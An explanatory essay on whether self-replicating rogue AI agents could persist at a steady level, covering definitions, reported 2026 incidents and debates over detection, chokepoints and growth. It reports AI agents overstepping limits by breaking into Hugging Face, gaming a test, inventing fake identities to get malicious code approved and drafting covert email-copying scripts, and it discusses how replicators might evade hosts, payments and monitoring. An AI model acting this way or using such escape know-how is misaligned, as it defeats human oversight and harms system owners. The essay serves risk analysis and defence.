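# Endemic rogue AI as a lasting condition that civilization survives

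## What it would mean for rogue AI to be endemic

Endemic rogue AI is a possible future in which AI agents that nobody controls keep copying themselves from computer to computer, and their number stays roughly steady. The agents would drain resources, as malware and invasive species do, by using up computing power, money and defenders' time. But they would not take over, and governments, firms and households would keep functioning.

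Some people expect defenders to clear a population of rogue AIs quickly, or to keep it too small to matter. Others expect it to last at a bounded level, and still others think that a population able to last could also grow or change into something much worse. Their arguments draw on computer security, epidemiology and ecology, and the vocabulary can be confusing because newspapers in 2026 used "rogue AI" for several quite different events.

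### What an agent consists of and how it can copy itself

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act as well as answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes three components. The model does the planning. A harness turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command, and turns the results back into text for the model to process. A scaffold adds tools, memory and other services. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and repeats, so it can try a second approach when the first fails. A program that sends one question to a model and prints the reply is not an agent in this sense.

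The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Computing an answer from the weights is called inference, and for the biggest models it takes a lot of specialised hardware. Few users ever have the weights of the model they use. They send their text over the internet to a company that runs the model and charges for it. Other models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download them and run them on their own machine. An agent's parts therefore don't have to be in the same place, which gives it two very different ways to self-replicate, meaning to make a working copy of itself on another machine without human help.

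A weight-carrying replicator copies the whole model and runs it on the new machine. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, from early 2026, puts the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte. A text-file replicator copies only the small files that make one agent different from another, and keeps calling a model hosted by someone else. The essay's example is OpenClaw, a free agent framework that became very popular in the first months of 2026, whose files of this kind total about 50 kilobytes. Over a slow home connection, a full megabyte of text uploads in about a second, while a terabyte would take more than nine days. A model with seven billion parameters at the same precision is about 14 gigabytes and would still take roughly three hours.

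A text-file replicator is small, but it depends on a model that someone else hosts. Its copies stop working if the host recognises them and refuses service, unless they can switch to another host, and somebody has to pay for the calls to the model. A weight-carrying replicator doesn't need such a host, but each copy needs a machine powerful enough to run the model. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that the text-file kind is less dangerous but will come first, because current models can already copy a few small files, whereas a model able to smuggle out its own weights and run elsewhere would be advanced enough to make takeover a real risk. That reasoning is sound for weights that a company guards, but weaker for open-weight models, because no agent has to steal them. A weight-carrying replicator of modest ability is therefore also conceivable. The essay credits RepliBench, a set of replication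 tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, with identifying the text-file case.

### When an agent counts as rogue

An agent that copies itself is not necessarily rogue. In a harmless example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, an owner tells her agent to set up a copy of itself on a rented server, and it does so while she sleeps. By morning she has two agents with the same files, both on accounts she controls.

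A rogue agent is an AI agent that keeps running and acting even though no person or organization authorizes it or can recall it, regardless of who launched it. Someone can recall an agent if they can stop all of its copies at will. A hosting company that finds and deletes one copy has not recalled the agent, because the other copies keep running.

The words "whoever first launched it" matter because people may well release such agents on purpose. The same essay describes a young technologist who was keen to create self-replicating agents and let them loose, and whom the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin tried and failed to dissuade. Agents released this way count as rogue once the person who launched them can no longer recall them. He may still approve of them, but withdrawing his approval would not stop them. By the same test, a fleet of agents that a criminal directs and can shut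 down is not rogue, even if it is illegal. If the police arrest him and the fleet keeps running with nobody able to stop it, the agents become rogue without any change to their code.

This definition deliberately leaves out motive because people disagree about what motives make an AI "rogue". In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told reporters that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne blamed negligence. Both may be right, but an agent that does exactly what it was trained to do is still rogue if nobody authorizes it and nobody can call it back. An agent with alarming aims is not rogue as long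 as its operator can switch it off.

On that reading, the July agents don't qualify, despite the headlines. They went far outside their brief, and nobody at OpenAI noticed for days. But ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that the company began shutting the runs down when its monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July. ITWeb also compares the agents with the self-sovereign agent, a narrower idea from researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley. A self-sovereign agent earns revenue, holds the money in a wallet whose keys it possesses, buys its own computing power and replicates. The July agents did none of those things, and somebody else paid for every machine they used. The rogue category is wider because it includes an agent that runs on hijacked computers and never earns or buys anything, as long as nobody can recall it.

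### Endemic populations and outbreaks that burn out

The word "endemic" describes a population of rogue agents rather than any one agent. Epidemiologists call a disease endemic in a place when it stays at a roughly steady level there without fresh cases from outside. Measles is not endemic in a remote village if it runs out of people to infect and disappears until a traveller brings it back. An outbreak of rogue agents could die out similarly once it ran out of machines with the security flaw it exploited, or once the single company whose model the copies were calling cut them off. An endemic disease is not necessarily mild; malaria, for example, is endemic in much of tropical Africa.

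A rogue AI population is endemic only if it can persist without fresh cases from outside. Suppose laboratory accidents and hobbyists together put ten new rogue agents a day onto the internet, and each runs for a week without copying itself before somebody removes it. About seventy would be running on any given day, month after month, but the population would not be endemic, because the count would fall to zero within a week if the new releases stopped. An endemic population would still be there, because its copies on average replace themselves before defenders remove them. The two situations can look identical in a chart of running copies, but they call for different remedies, since the first can be ended by stopping the releases.

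Public health also has terms for how far defenders can reduce a disease. *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) sets out the definitions that a workshop of disease specialists had discussed the year before. These definitions apply fairly well to software.

| Term | Meaning for a disease | Dowdle's example | Counterpart for rogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A locally acceptable level, which continuing effort maintains | Diarrhoeal diseases | Copies still run, at a number and a cost that people tolerate |
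| Elimination | Zero in a defined area, with continuing effort to keep it there | Measles, poliomyelitis | No copies on one country's machines, or one cloud company's |
| Eradication | Permanent zero worldwide, after which the effort can stop | Smallpox | No copies running anywhere, and no need to keep looking |
| Extinction | The infectious agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | None | No stored copy of the files or weights either |

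Dowdle also distinguishes eliminating a disease from eliminating the infection that causes it. Cases of neonatal tetanus can fall to zero in a country whose soil is still full of the bacterium. Similarly, good defences might reduce the damage from rogue agents to almost nothing while many copies kept running, so the number of copies in a given year may be a poor guide to the losses.

A threat can be both endemic and controlled. Most countries control several endemic diseases tolerably well, and a disease can be eliminated in one place while it persists elsewhere. Eradication demands more, because it requires that the effort can safely end. The world eradicated smallpox, although laboratories still hold the virus. For a rogue agent, the equivalent of those laboratory stocks could be any backup disk with the right 50 kilobytes on it, or any computer onto which someone has downloaded an open-weight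 model. If anyone can restart the population from such a copy, somebody has to keep watching. In Dowdle's terms, a world with no running copies but a permanent watch has achieved elimination everywhere but not eradication.

### Chronic and terminal outcomes

In a chronic outcome, rogue agents keep causing harm, but civilization keeps control of its own future. A terminal outcome permanently ends human control of the future, through extinction or takeover. The difference is whether people can still recover, regardless of how much damage the agents do. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a mild chronic outcome when it compares its subject to computer viruses, which cause real losses of money, time and trust but do not threaten civilization.

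Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a much harsher scenario in a September 2026 essay. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet "with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked machines), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports. That would be dreadful, but it would be chronic as long as people could still fight the botnet and rebuild. It would be terminal if the agents used their hold on the internet to end human control permanently. The chronic condition may lead to the terminal one, and how likely that is remains one of the main points in dispute.

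### Where the worry came from

The concern predates any AI agent capable enough to warrant it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces it to July 2023, when the testing organization METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a threat it named autonomous replication and adaptation. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) give the fullest early statement in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They define an AI system as having this capability to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, use it or other resources to get more computing power, install its weights and scaffolding on new systems while improving itself, and recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

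Kinniment and colleagues left escape from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative after somebody had leaked or stolen the weights, when the agent would have nothing to escape from. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models and agents that people release on purpose.

They then built four simple agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a targeted phishing attack against a consenting student. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and completed many of the steps, but failed to recover when something went wrong. Even the hardest tasks were easier than surviving unaided in the real world, so Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were "far from capable" of it. They also warned that their tests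 could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models. The tests date from 2023 and don't show what present systems can do.

Their reason for worrying has held up better. They argued that once an AI system can multiply outside human control, it is much harder to put an upper limit on the harm it might do, because it could run for years as thousands or millions of copies. Some of the harms they had in mind could end civilization or come close, such as copies designing biological weapons or training more advanced successors. Others were ordinary crimes at great scale, such as ransomware and blackmail, and a lasting population of AIs that committed only those would be a chronic problem. The 2023 definition covers both kinds of harm without specifying which is more likely.

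### What had happened by December 2026

Three years later there were real incidents to classify, and Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, as human criminals and computer worms have done for decades. Breaking out is getting past a developer's confinement. Both have happened, and the attack on Hugging Face is his running example. He describes the other two, full escape and insider infiltration (the misuse of a trusted position inside an organization), as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

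Full escape is the kind that matters for persistence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described it to reporters as an AI system running on hardware that its developer does not control, where it either pays for the service itself or goes unnoticed by whoever does pay. "They can't unplug you," Gulf News quoted him as saying. An endemic population would need to start with full escape or a deliberate release, then self-replicate fast enough to make up for losses. It would not strictly need a breakout or a break-in, both of which have already happened, because somebody could deliberately launch a text-file replicator that runs on free or paid hosting.

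News coverage up to early December 2026 contains no confirmed self-sustaining population of rogue AI. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into an exploited containment flaw, a misconfigured evaluation, a failure in how a coding tool's host machine extended trust, and a controlled study with decoys. None of these is a population. One person's blog is thin evidence alone, but other reporting supports the same conclusion. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, also from late November, leads with two cases involving OpenAI's agents. In the more recent one, an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them. When outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase that month, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence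 was to blame. The explanations that emerged, according to IBTimes UK, were a network-capacity issue, a router installation and a software bug.

How reassuring this is depends on how well anyone is looking for rogue AI. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that a copy that does nothing conspicuous looks like any other web application that calls a language model. A handful of quiet rogue agents could probably exist today without anybody knowing. A large population would be harder to miss, because every copy uses computing power that someone is billed for.

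## The case that rogue agents would be cleared or stay negligible

Sceptics point out that running a language model takes hardware, electricity and bandwidth, each of which has an owner who can notice and object. They conclude that a population of rogue agents would either be detected and shut down or stay too small to matter.

### The noise of copying a model

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, argues that an AI agent that copies its own weights between machines would be too easy to detect. He was responding to a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which language models broke into test machines and copied themselves onto them. Such an agent has to transfer its weights to every new machine, which O'Reilly put at about 100 gigabytes each time. He told The Guardian that for a skilled intruder this is "like walking through a fine china store swinging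 around a ball and chain". He also considered the test networks easy targets, because the researchers had planted the weaknesses, and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

His figure is realistic. The weight file in Palisade's tests was about 119 gigabytes, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Sending it would use all of a 100-megabit connection for more than two and a half hours. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told the same outlet that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself, because it needs too much hardware.

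But the argument assumes a large model and a network that somebody monitors. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), ordinary botnets often run on poorly secured television boxes, smart appliances and security cameras. Few households read their traffic logs. Models can also be smaller. One with nine billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly the size of a high-definition film. A text-file replicator's 50 kilobytes would go unnoticed in ordinary web traffic.

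Smaller models are less able, however, which makes O'Reilly's case stronger than it first looks. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported Anthropic's tests of replication on cheap devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the models able to finish the job were too big for such devices, while the models that fitted could not finish it reliably. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the tests showed no self-replication at all, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The model directing the copying was indeed running on a separate server. So in October 2026 the objection still held for replicators that carry their own weights on cheap hardware.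 Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that a small model would reach the necessary ability by the end of the year if past progress continued.

### Hardware, accounts and payments as chokepoints

A rogue agent needs a model, a machine to run it on and, unless it steals the use of both, money. Companies and governments control much of the supply of all three, so they can refuse it service at a few chokepoints without hunting down every copy.

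John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues that hardware would limit rogue agents. He told Gulf News that the smart versions of current models need massive data centres and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He added in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that advanced chips are scarce, governments restrict their export, and agents would need human help to get many more. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas says criminals would face the same limit, because they would need dedicated computing resources for long enough to do serious damage.

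*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that rogue agents in data centres would be fairly simple to switch off. It also proposes stricter identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, so that an agent could not easily earn or spend money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of AI and cryptocurrency, provides some evidence that such checks work, citing earlier tests in which models had particular trouble with identity verification. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 replication tests, models handled cloud companies' interfaces well but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access.

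Those results are becoming outdated, though. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a later incident at the same institute, in which an agent under test invented several fake identities and used them to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Deceiving a maintainer is a step towards passing a bank's identity check, though not equivalent to it. An agent could also avoid some bank checks by using cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, partly because an agent that can hold money is closer to buying its own computing power. The agent would still have to find a seller who accepted cryptocurrency without checking the buyer's identity.

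People disagree about how hard it would be to cut rogue agents off from computing power. In one online exchange about AI risk, a participant argued that it would be hard to stop the agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. The participant also thought they would become easier to detect as they did more work. The other side replied that untracked gaming and data-centre chips are spread all over the world, and that strict rules in the United States and allied countries would leave sellers elsewhere. One contributor had rented three servers the week before, each with eight high-end chips, without anyone checking their identity.

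The anecdote shows only that sellers were not checking, and a government could require them to. More importantly, the people who argued that rogue agents would persist accepted that the world could limit the scale of rogue operations and shut them out of most of the chip supply. They claimed only that a determined effort might still fail to remove every one.

Chokepoints are good at limiting a population but less good at ending it, because no single defender controls all of them. Reid and colleagues make this point about agents in open environments, where no party has the authority to shut down a loose population everywhere. Agents on hijacked home computers bypass the billing system, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* concedes that agents scattered across personal computers would be much harder to shut down.

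Thickstun's hardware limit also applies mainly to the most capable models. Palisade's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), reports that the smaller models it tested ran on a single data-centre chip that rents for one to two dollars an hour. A copy that paid its own rent would need $24 to $48 a day. That is a real burden for an agent with no legal income, but the agent would not need a massive data centre.

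For text-file replicators the tightest chokepoint is the host of the model, but it is a leaky one, because many companies host open-weight models.

### Richer rivals and better defenders

Even if rogue agents found machines and money, they would still have competitors. In the same online exchange, a participant who thought rogue agents would be hard to clear agreed that it would be surprising if they could compete with legitimate organizations that had many more chips. An agent selling its work would have to conceal what it was and could not sign an enforceable contract, while its customers could buy similar work from a legal service that probably used a better model.

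A rogue agent that stole machines would compete with criminals, whose programs are far smaller and faster than any language model. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) describes how rival operators rushed to seize as many as 95,000 hijacked devices left without a controller after US authorities broke up one botnet. A botnet called Aisuru took more than a quarter of them. A rogue agent would have to beat such rivals to machines while moving several gigabytes of its own data. It would also face defenders with AI models, often larger than any it could run.

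Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia, told CBS News that the diversity of the internet's routers is a defense. They come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems, so no single flaw gives access to all of them.

He was talking about a takeover of the internet, and his argument answers that fear well, but it is weaker against a population that needs only a small share of the machines. The lack of a central switch also hinders defenders, who would have to clean up all those different devices separately. Diversity may also be a weaker barrier to AI than to fixed programs, since a nine-billion-parameter model in Zhou and Freeman's tests got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. However, setting up software on a machine one already controls is much easier than breaking into it.

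Rogue agents could lose a competition and still survive. They would be excluded only if their rivals and the defenders left them without the resources to keep running, and many machines are badly defended. Gulf News contrasts a company like Google, which could strengthen its defences, with schools, hospitals and water systems, which can take years to patch their software. A powerful defensive model doesn't protect a school that hasn't installed it. The 95,000 devices were also still open to attack after the authorities had dealt with the original botnet.

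### Negligence, and agents with no goal of their own

Misra and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the SentinelOne researcher who called the Hugging Face attack negligence, object to how people interpret the events of 2026. Guerrero-Saade sits on the Frontier Risk Council of OpenAI, the company he was criticizing. Misra told Gulf News that the security of the test environments was extremely lax. He said the agents communicated "because they were rewarded for communicating with each other".

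Techdirt agrees that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software as a person. According to its account of METR's investigation, the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test they were taking, and they attacked Hugging Face for that purpose. Nothing suggests that they were trying to secure a future for themselves.

If these critics are right, an agent that has finished its task, or lost any chance of finishing it, has no reason to keep running. Neither man says this explicitly, but it follows from what they do say. Better test environments would prevent most escapes, and the few agents that escaped would soon stop or break down. Rogue AI would then be a series of industrial accidents, each of which would end and have a company responsible for it.

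This argument is persuasive about the incidents so far, but it is weaker as a forecast because people can deliberately give an agent the goal of persisting. Palisade's paper treats deliberate release by humans as one of its two main threats and warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to do it.

The other gap is that a population can persist without any of its members trying to. Of a thousand abandoned agents, 990 might stop when their tasks end, while the other ten contain some fault or leftover instruction that makes them restart and copy themselves. If those ten copy faster than defenders remove them, nearly all the agents running a year later will be their descendants. This is natural selection, which also works on computer viruses and bacteria, though they have no motives. Reid and colleagues describe a mundane way for it to begin, in which an organization believes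 it has retired its agents but copies keep running and using resources without oversight.

However, selection can begin only after at least one agent has made working copies that can also copy themselves. Misra's and Guerrero-Saade's argument is therefore a reason to expect few founding agents, and competent operators could reduce that number further. The argument has little bearing on what happens after one succeeds.

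### Vanishing and adding little are different claims

Michael Bailey studied Mirai, a botnet that hijacked hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016. He expects AI to change who does the work of building botnets and what it costs, but not to make botnets do anything new (Bonifacic, *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, 2026). Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School told Live Science that Palisade's replicator was "a worm with a planner attached". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's October post (Global News, *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, 2026).

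Such remarks are claims that rogue agents would add little to the malware that already exists, though people often hear them as predictions that the agents will not last. A population of agents could add little and still persist for decades. Bailey still expects self-replicating models to arrive. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is mostly about how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, also allows that some replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm.

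Botnets are already a large problem. Jacobs reports that one grew from 74,000 Android television devices in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025, when Google told a court that it had dismantled the network. A rogue AI population on 100,000 such devices would have been about one per cent of that size. It could be endemic, replacing its losses indefinitely, while its damage barely showed in annual cybercrime figures.

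The claim that rogue agents would add little is plausible, at least for the next few years. Bailey's point about costs allows for more botnets if AI makes them cheaper to build. But most of the increase would probably come from criminals directing AI for profit, which Watkins considers the more immediate worry. Those agents are not rogue as long as the criminals can recall them. The claim would be weaker if replicators could work out new ways into devices as they went, a possibility Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver raised with Global News.

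The claim that rogue agents would vanish is harder to defend than the claim that they would stay negligible. The comparison with malware counts against it, because botnets appeared early in the internet's history and still exist. The comparison is imperfect because criminals rebuild the botnets they lose, while a rogue population would have to rebuild itself. But it would also have no owner for the police to arrest.

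The best reason to expect rogue agents to vanish is still O'Reilly and Thickstun's argument that the models able to replicate are too large to hide and too demanding to run on most machines. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said nobody yet knows how likely AI models are to spread on their own, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Much depends on whether smaller models become able to replicate before the devices they could run on become harder to break into.

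## The case that they would persist at a bounded level

Few people defend both parts of the forecast, that rogue agents would last indefinitely and that they wouldn't grow out of control. *Personality Self-Replicators* comes closest, arguing that replicators made of text files could be hard to remove and would do roughly the kind of damage that computer viruses do. Researchers at Anthropic expect replicators that carry their own model weights to spread slowly and persist, but they don't claim that the spread would level off.

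### Four ways to shut down a text-file replicator

The essay compares these agents to computer viruses because both need a host system and could have goals such as profit, mischief or survival. It counts both damage and spending on defence as costs of viruses. Its example is the malware Emotet. In 2021 law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized Emotet's servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again.

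Criminals ran Emotet, so its return shows that a threat can outlast a large police operation, but not that software can sustain itself. Unlike an ordinary virus, an AI agent might also find another way in after a patch closes the flaw it exploited, and it might use the computing power of the machines it takes over to gain new abilities. Viruses are therefore better evidence that rogue AI could persist than that its damage would stay limited.

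Once defenders notice an agent, the most direct remedy is for the hosting company to shut down its server. This works well against an agent that is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary host, but less well against one that hides or runs on a network of machines that no single company controls. The essay began as a response to Moltbunker, a project that advertised such a network, where AI agents could run and copy themselves without a gatekeeper. Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam, according to the essay, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year. Somebody might still be able to switch it off, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". But the paper also points out that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, so a network of this kind can be very durable.

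The company that runs the model can also refuse service. In early 2026 only the most capable models could keep an agent going for long, so a few companies could have cut off most text-file replicators. According to the essay, this control will probably weaken as more models, including open-weight ones, become good enough. An agent can also disguise its requests so that no single one looks suspicious.

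A third approach is to cut off the money. Banks can easily block a credit card, but cryptocurrency tokens are harder to block. Because new tokens are so easy to issue, the essay tentatively suggests that agents might move between them faster than anyone could shut them down. But a new token is worth nothing until somebody wants to buy it, so an agent that abandoned an old one could lose its savings. People had already used agents to try to earn money through prediction markets, odd jobs and token launches. Many of these ventures failed and some succeeded, but it was difficult to tell success from hype, since one of the products being sold was a guide to making money with OpenClaw.

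Defenders could also exploit security flaws in the framework that the agents run on. Attackers found many in OpenClaw, and most software that agents write is probably vulnerable too. But OpenClaw's developers were patching quickly and had growing access to funding. Legitimate users want the flaws fixed, and the same updates protect any rogue copy that installs them.

The essay concludes that shutdown could range from simple to very difficult, and that the hardest case is an agent using an open-weight model on a network like the one Moltbunker promised. It may underrate what defenders could do together, because each copy needs a host, a model and money. If hosts, model companies and payment firms each missed 30 per cent of the copies, and their mistakes were unrelated, fewer than three copies in a hundred would get past all of them. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, since an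 agent on an unregulated host is also likely to use an unregulated payment system. Even three survivors would need only about five doublings to restore a population of a hundred.

According to the essay, defenders may be able to suppress such agents before they have spread far, at least for a while, but this could be much harder or even impossible once the agents have begun to evolve. The essay advises hosting services, model companies and financial firms to plan their response before the first case appears.

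### Why cheap copying would fill the available space

A commenter on the essay expected text-file replicators to be strongly r-selected, the biologists' term for species that, like dandelions, produce many offspring and put few resources into each. As soon as some part of the internet could support a few replicators, the commenter expected them to multiply rapidly there and in similar parts nearby until they reached carrying capacity.

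Suppose an agent owns one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, which the commenter estimates would buy about 500 million tokens of a model's work. Hosts charge by the token, which is a fragment of text. The agent could give everything to one copy or split it equally among a hundred, leaving each with five million tokens to become self-supporting. Agents in 2026 were bad at keeping their money. If each copy has a 90 per cent chance of losing it, a single copy has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. With a hundred copies, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 38,000, provided their losses are independent.

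The copies run almost identical files, however, so a trick that empties one wallet may empty them all, as the commenter acknowledged. Splitting the money also gives each copy less time to find an income. If finding one takes 20 million tokens, all hundred copies run out of money, whereas a single copy with the whole sum could have succeeded. The essay's author wondered in reply whether the same environment could also support agents that make fewer, better-funded copies, perhaps at a later stage.

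The commenter also expected agents to work out which changes would help them and then launch a modified copy. One family of replicators could occupy many niches this way, even though the original files suited only one.

If this is right, deleting copies would do little lasting good. If a niche supports a thousand agents and defenders remove nine hundred, the population would soon return to a thousand, and the agents left to refill the niche might be the hardiest. Defenders would do better to shrink the niche, for instance by closing the free accounts that agents use or protecting the people they defraud. The argument doesn't establish how many agents the niche can support, which could be a few hundred incompetent scammers or several million.

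The commenter gave about even odds of seeing such replicators by the end of 2026. By early December, nobody had confirmed a self-sustaining population. If copying immediately fills every niche, either no niche yet supported such agents or no agent able to exploit one had escaped.

### What Anthropic expects

Zhou and Freeman, who work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, similarly expect that replicators carrying their own model weights would persist. They think a replicator on household devices might take days to double its numbers, and that it would be hard to stop because it has no central point to shut off. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, found their end-of-year estimate for small models a little early. He told Bonifacic that he would have started to worry seriously around the summer of 2027.

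A replicator that spreads slowly can still reach a large population. If it doubled every three days and lost no copies, one copy would become more than 100,000 in about 51 days. That is slower than some conventional malware and gives defenders weeks to respond, but many owners of television boxes and smart ovens will take longer than that or never respond.

Anthropic predicts a future "awash with agents" on every type of hardware, some of it outside human control, and calls this "a prediction that goes beyond our experiments", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Anthropic ends its post by urging people to make their systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*.

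That is a clear expectation of persistence, but it is much less clear about scale. Anthropic describes several possible forms in passages quoted by Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. One is a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured machines, which is close to an endemic population. Another is a powerful model that rapidly breaks into data centres, and a third cheats people out of computing credits. The company also regards slow replicators as an early sign of faster, more aggressive ones. Someone who expects that sequence is predicting at most an endemic phase, which may not last.

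Anthropic identifies one constraint that could limit the number of replicators. A replicator has to trade speed against stealth, TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports, because sending several gigabytes to each new device leaves traces, as does unusual traffic between machines. A cautious replicator might survive longer but would copy itself less often. This favours defenders who monitor their networks, but it would have less effect where nobody does.

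### Agents that people tolerate because they trade

The commenter who expected the first replicators to be clumsy fraudsters was more hopeful about later ones. Theft, fraud and blackmail are a small part of the economy compared with trade that benefits both sides. If that remains true, most self-replicating agents would support themselves by providing something useful, and people would be glad to have them around. The population would then persist partly because few people wanted to remove it.

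Trade dwarfs crime, but people trade honestly partly because courts enforce contracts and a bad reputation follows a person. A rogue agent could abandon its name and start again. The essay plausibly expects agents to undercut human workers, but legal AI services would still be stronger competitors.

A willing customer also doesn't prove that the agent is harmless. TechRadar reports Anthropic's suggestion that a replicator on hijacked household devices might cover its costs by selling access to its model through a freelancing site. The buyer would get a fair deal, but the devices' owners would be paying for the electricity. The commenter's description would fit only an agent that rented its machines honestly.

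Some people are keen to create such agents. One young technologist has a project called Automaton and holds a Thiel fellowship, a grant for young people who want to build things outside university. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, Vitalik Buterin told him the project was a bad idea, even though it superficially resembles some of Buterin's own. The essay doesn't give Buterin's reasons, but it compares the project to pouring petrol on a fire. One strong reason for caution is that anyone who releases a self-replicating agent gives up control before finding out how its copies will make money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of giving agents cryptocurrency, though it leaves open which of those dangers are realistic.

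A tolerated agent can still be rogue. A company might rent it a server and a customer might buy a translation from it, but neither can recall it. City pigeons are similar. They descend from domestic birds and most people put up with them, but they have no owner who could call them in. If governments licensed the agents and kept a working way to stop every copy, the agents would be under an authority and would no longer be rogue, even if nobody owned them.

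Tolerance could also shelter harmful agents. If most unowned agents are welcome, a hosting company that finds one has to judge it by its conduct, whereas it could delete the agent on sight if all were unwelcome. Suppose 10,000 unowned agents are running and 2 per cent are fraudsters. A test that catches nine in ten fraudsters and wrongly flags one in twenty honest agents would flag 180 fraudsters and 490 honest agents. If the company deleted every flagged agent, most of those deleted would be harmless. Investigating them first would give the fraudsters time to copy themselves. According to the essay, it may become very challenging even to tell harmless agents under a responsible person's control from unacceptable ones.

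Honest agents could also give rogue ones practical help by selling them services or hiring them. According to the essay, once money is circulating among agents, it can pass between them both legitimately and illegitimately. A lawful income would raise the carrying capacity, because the rogue population would no longer depend on theft.

Tolerating rogue agents might draw them into the open. An agent that trades with steady customers has something to lose, so a hosting company could require it to register and post a deposit. That would help defenders tell traders from fraudsters. But registration protects the public best when somebody can shut down a registered agent and all its copies, and an agent under that kind of control is no longer rogue.

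### What would have to be true for the balance to last

Every version of this forecast requires copies to replace themselves at least as fast as people remove them. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic says a network of hijacked devices could keep growing if those devices infected enough others. Nobody knows yet whether they would. The company's tests used a simplified network without some of the usual security measures, so they can't show how fast people would remove copies from the real internet.

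Something must also stop the growth. If defenders remove 10 per cent of the copies each day while the survivors' new copies add 12 per cent, the population grows by 2 per cent a day and doubles every five weeks. It levels off only if, as the numbers rise, copying gets harder or defenders remove a larger share of the copies. Replicators might run out of badly secured devices, or of people who fall for their scams. Defenders might also ignore a thousand copies but mobilise against a million, and the population would then settle near the largest size people would tolerate. That response seems the most likely to produce a bounded level, but it assumes that defenders could still shrink a large population.

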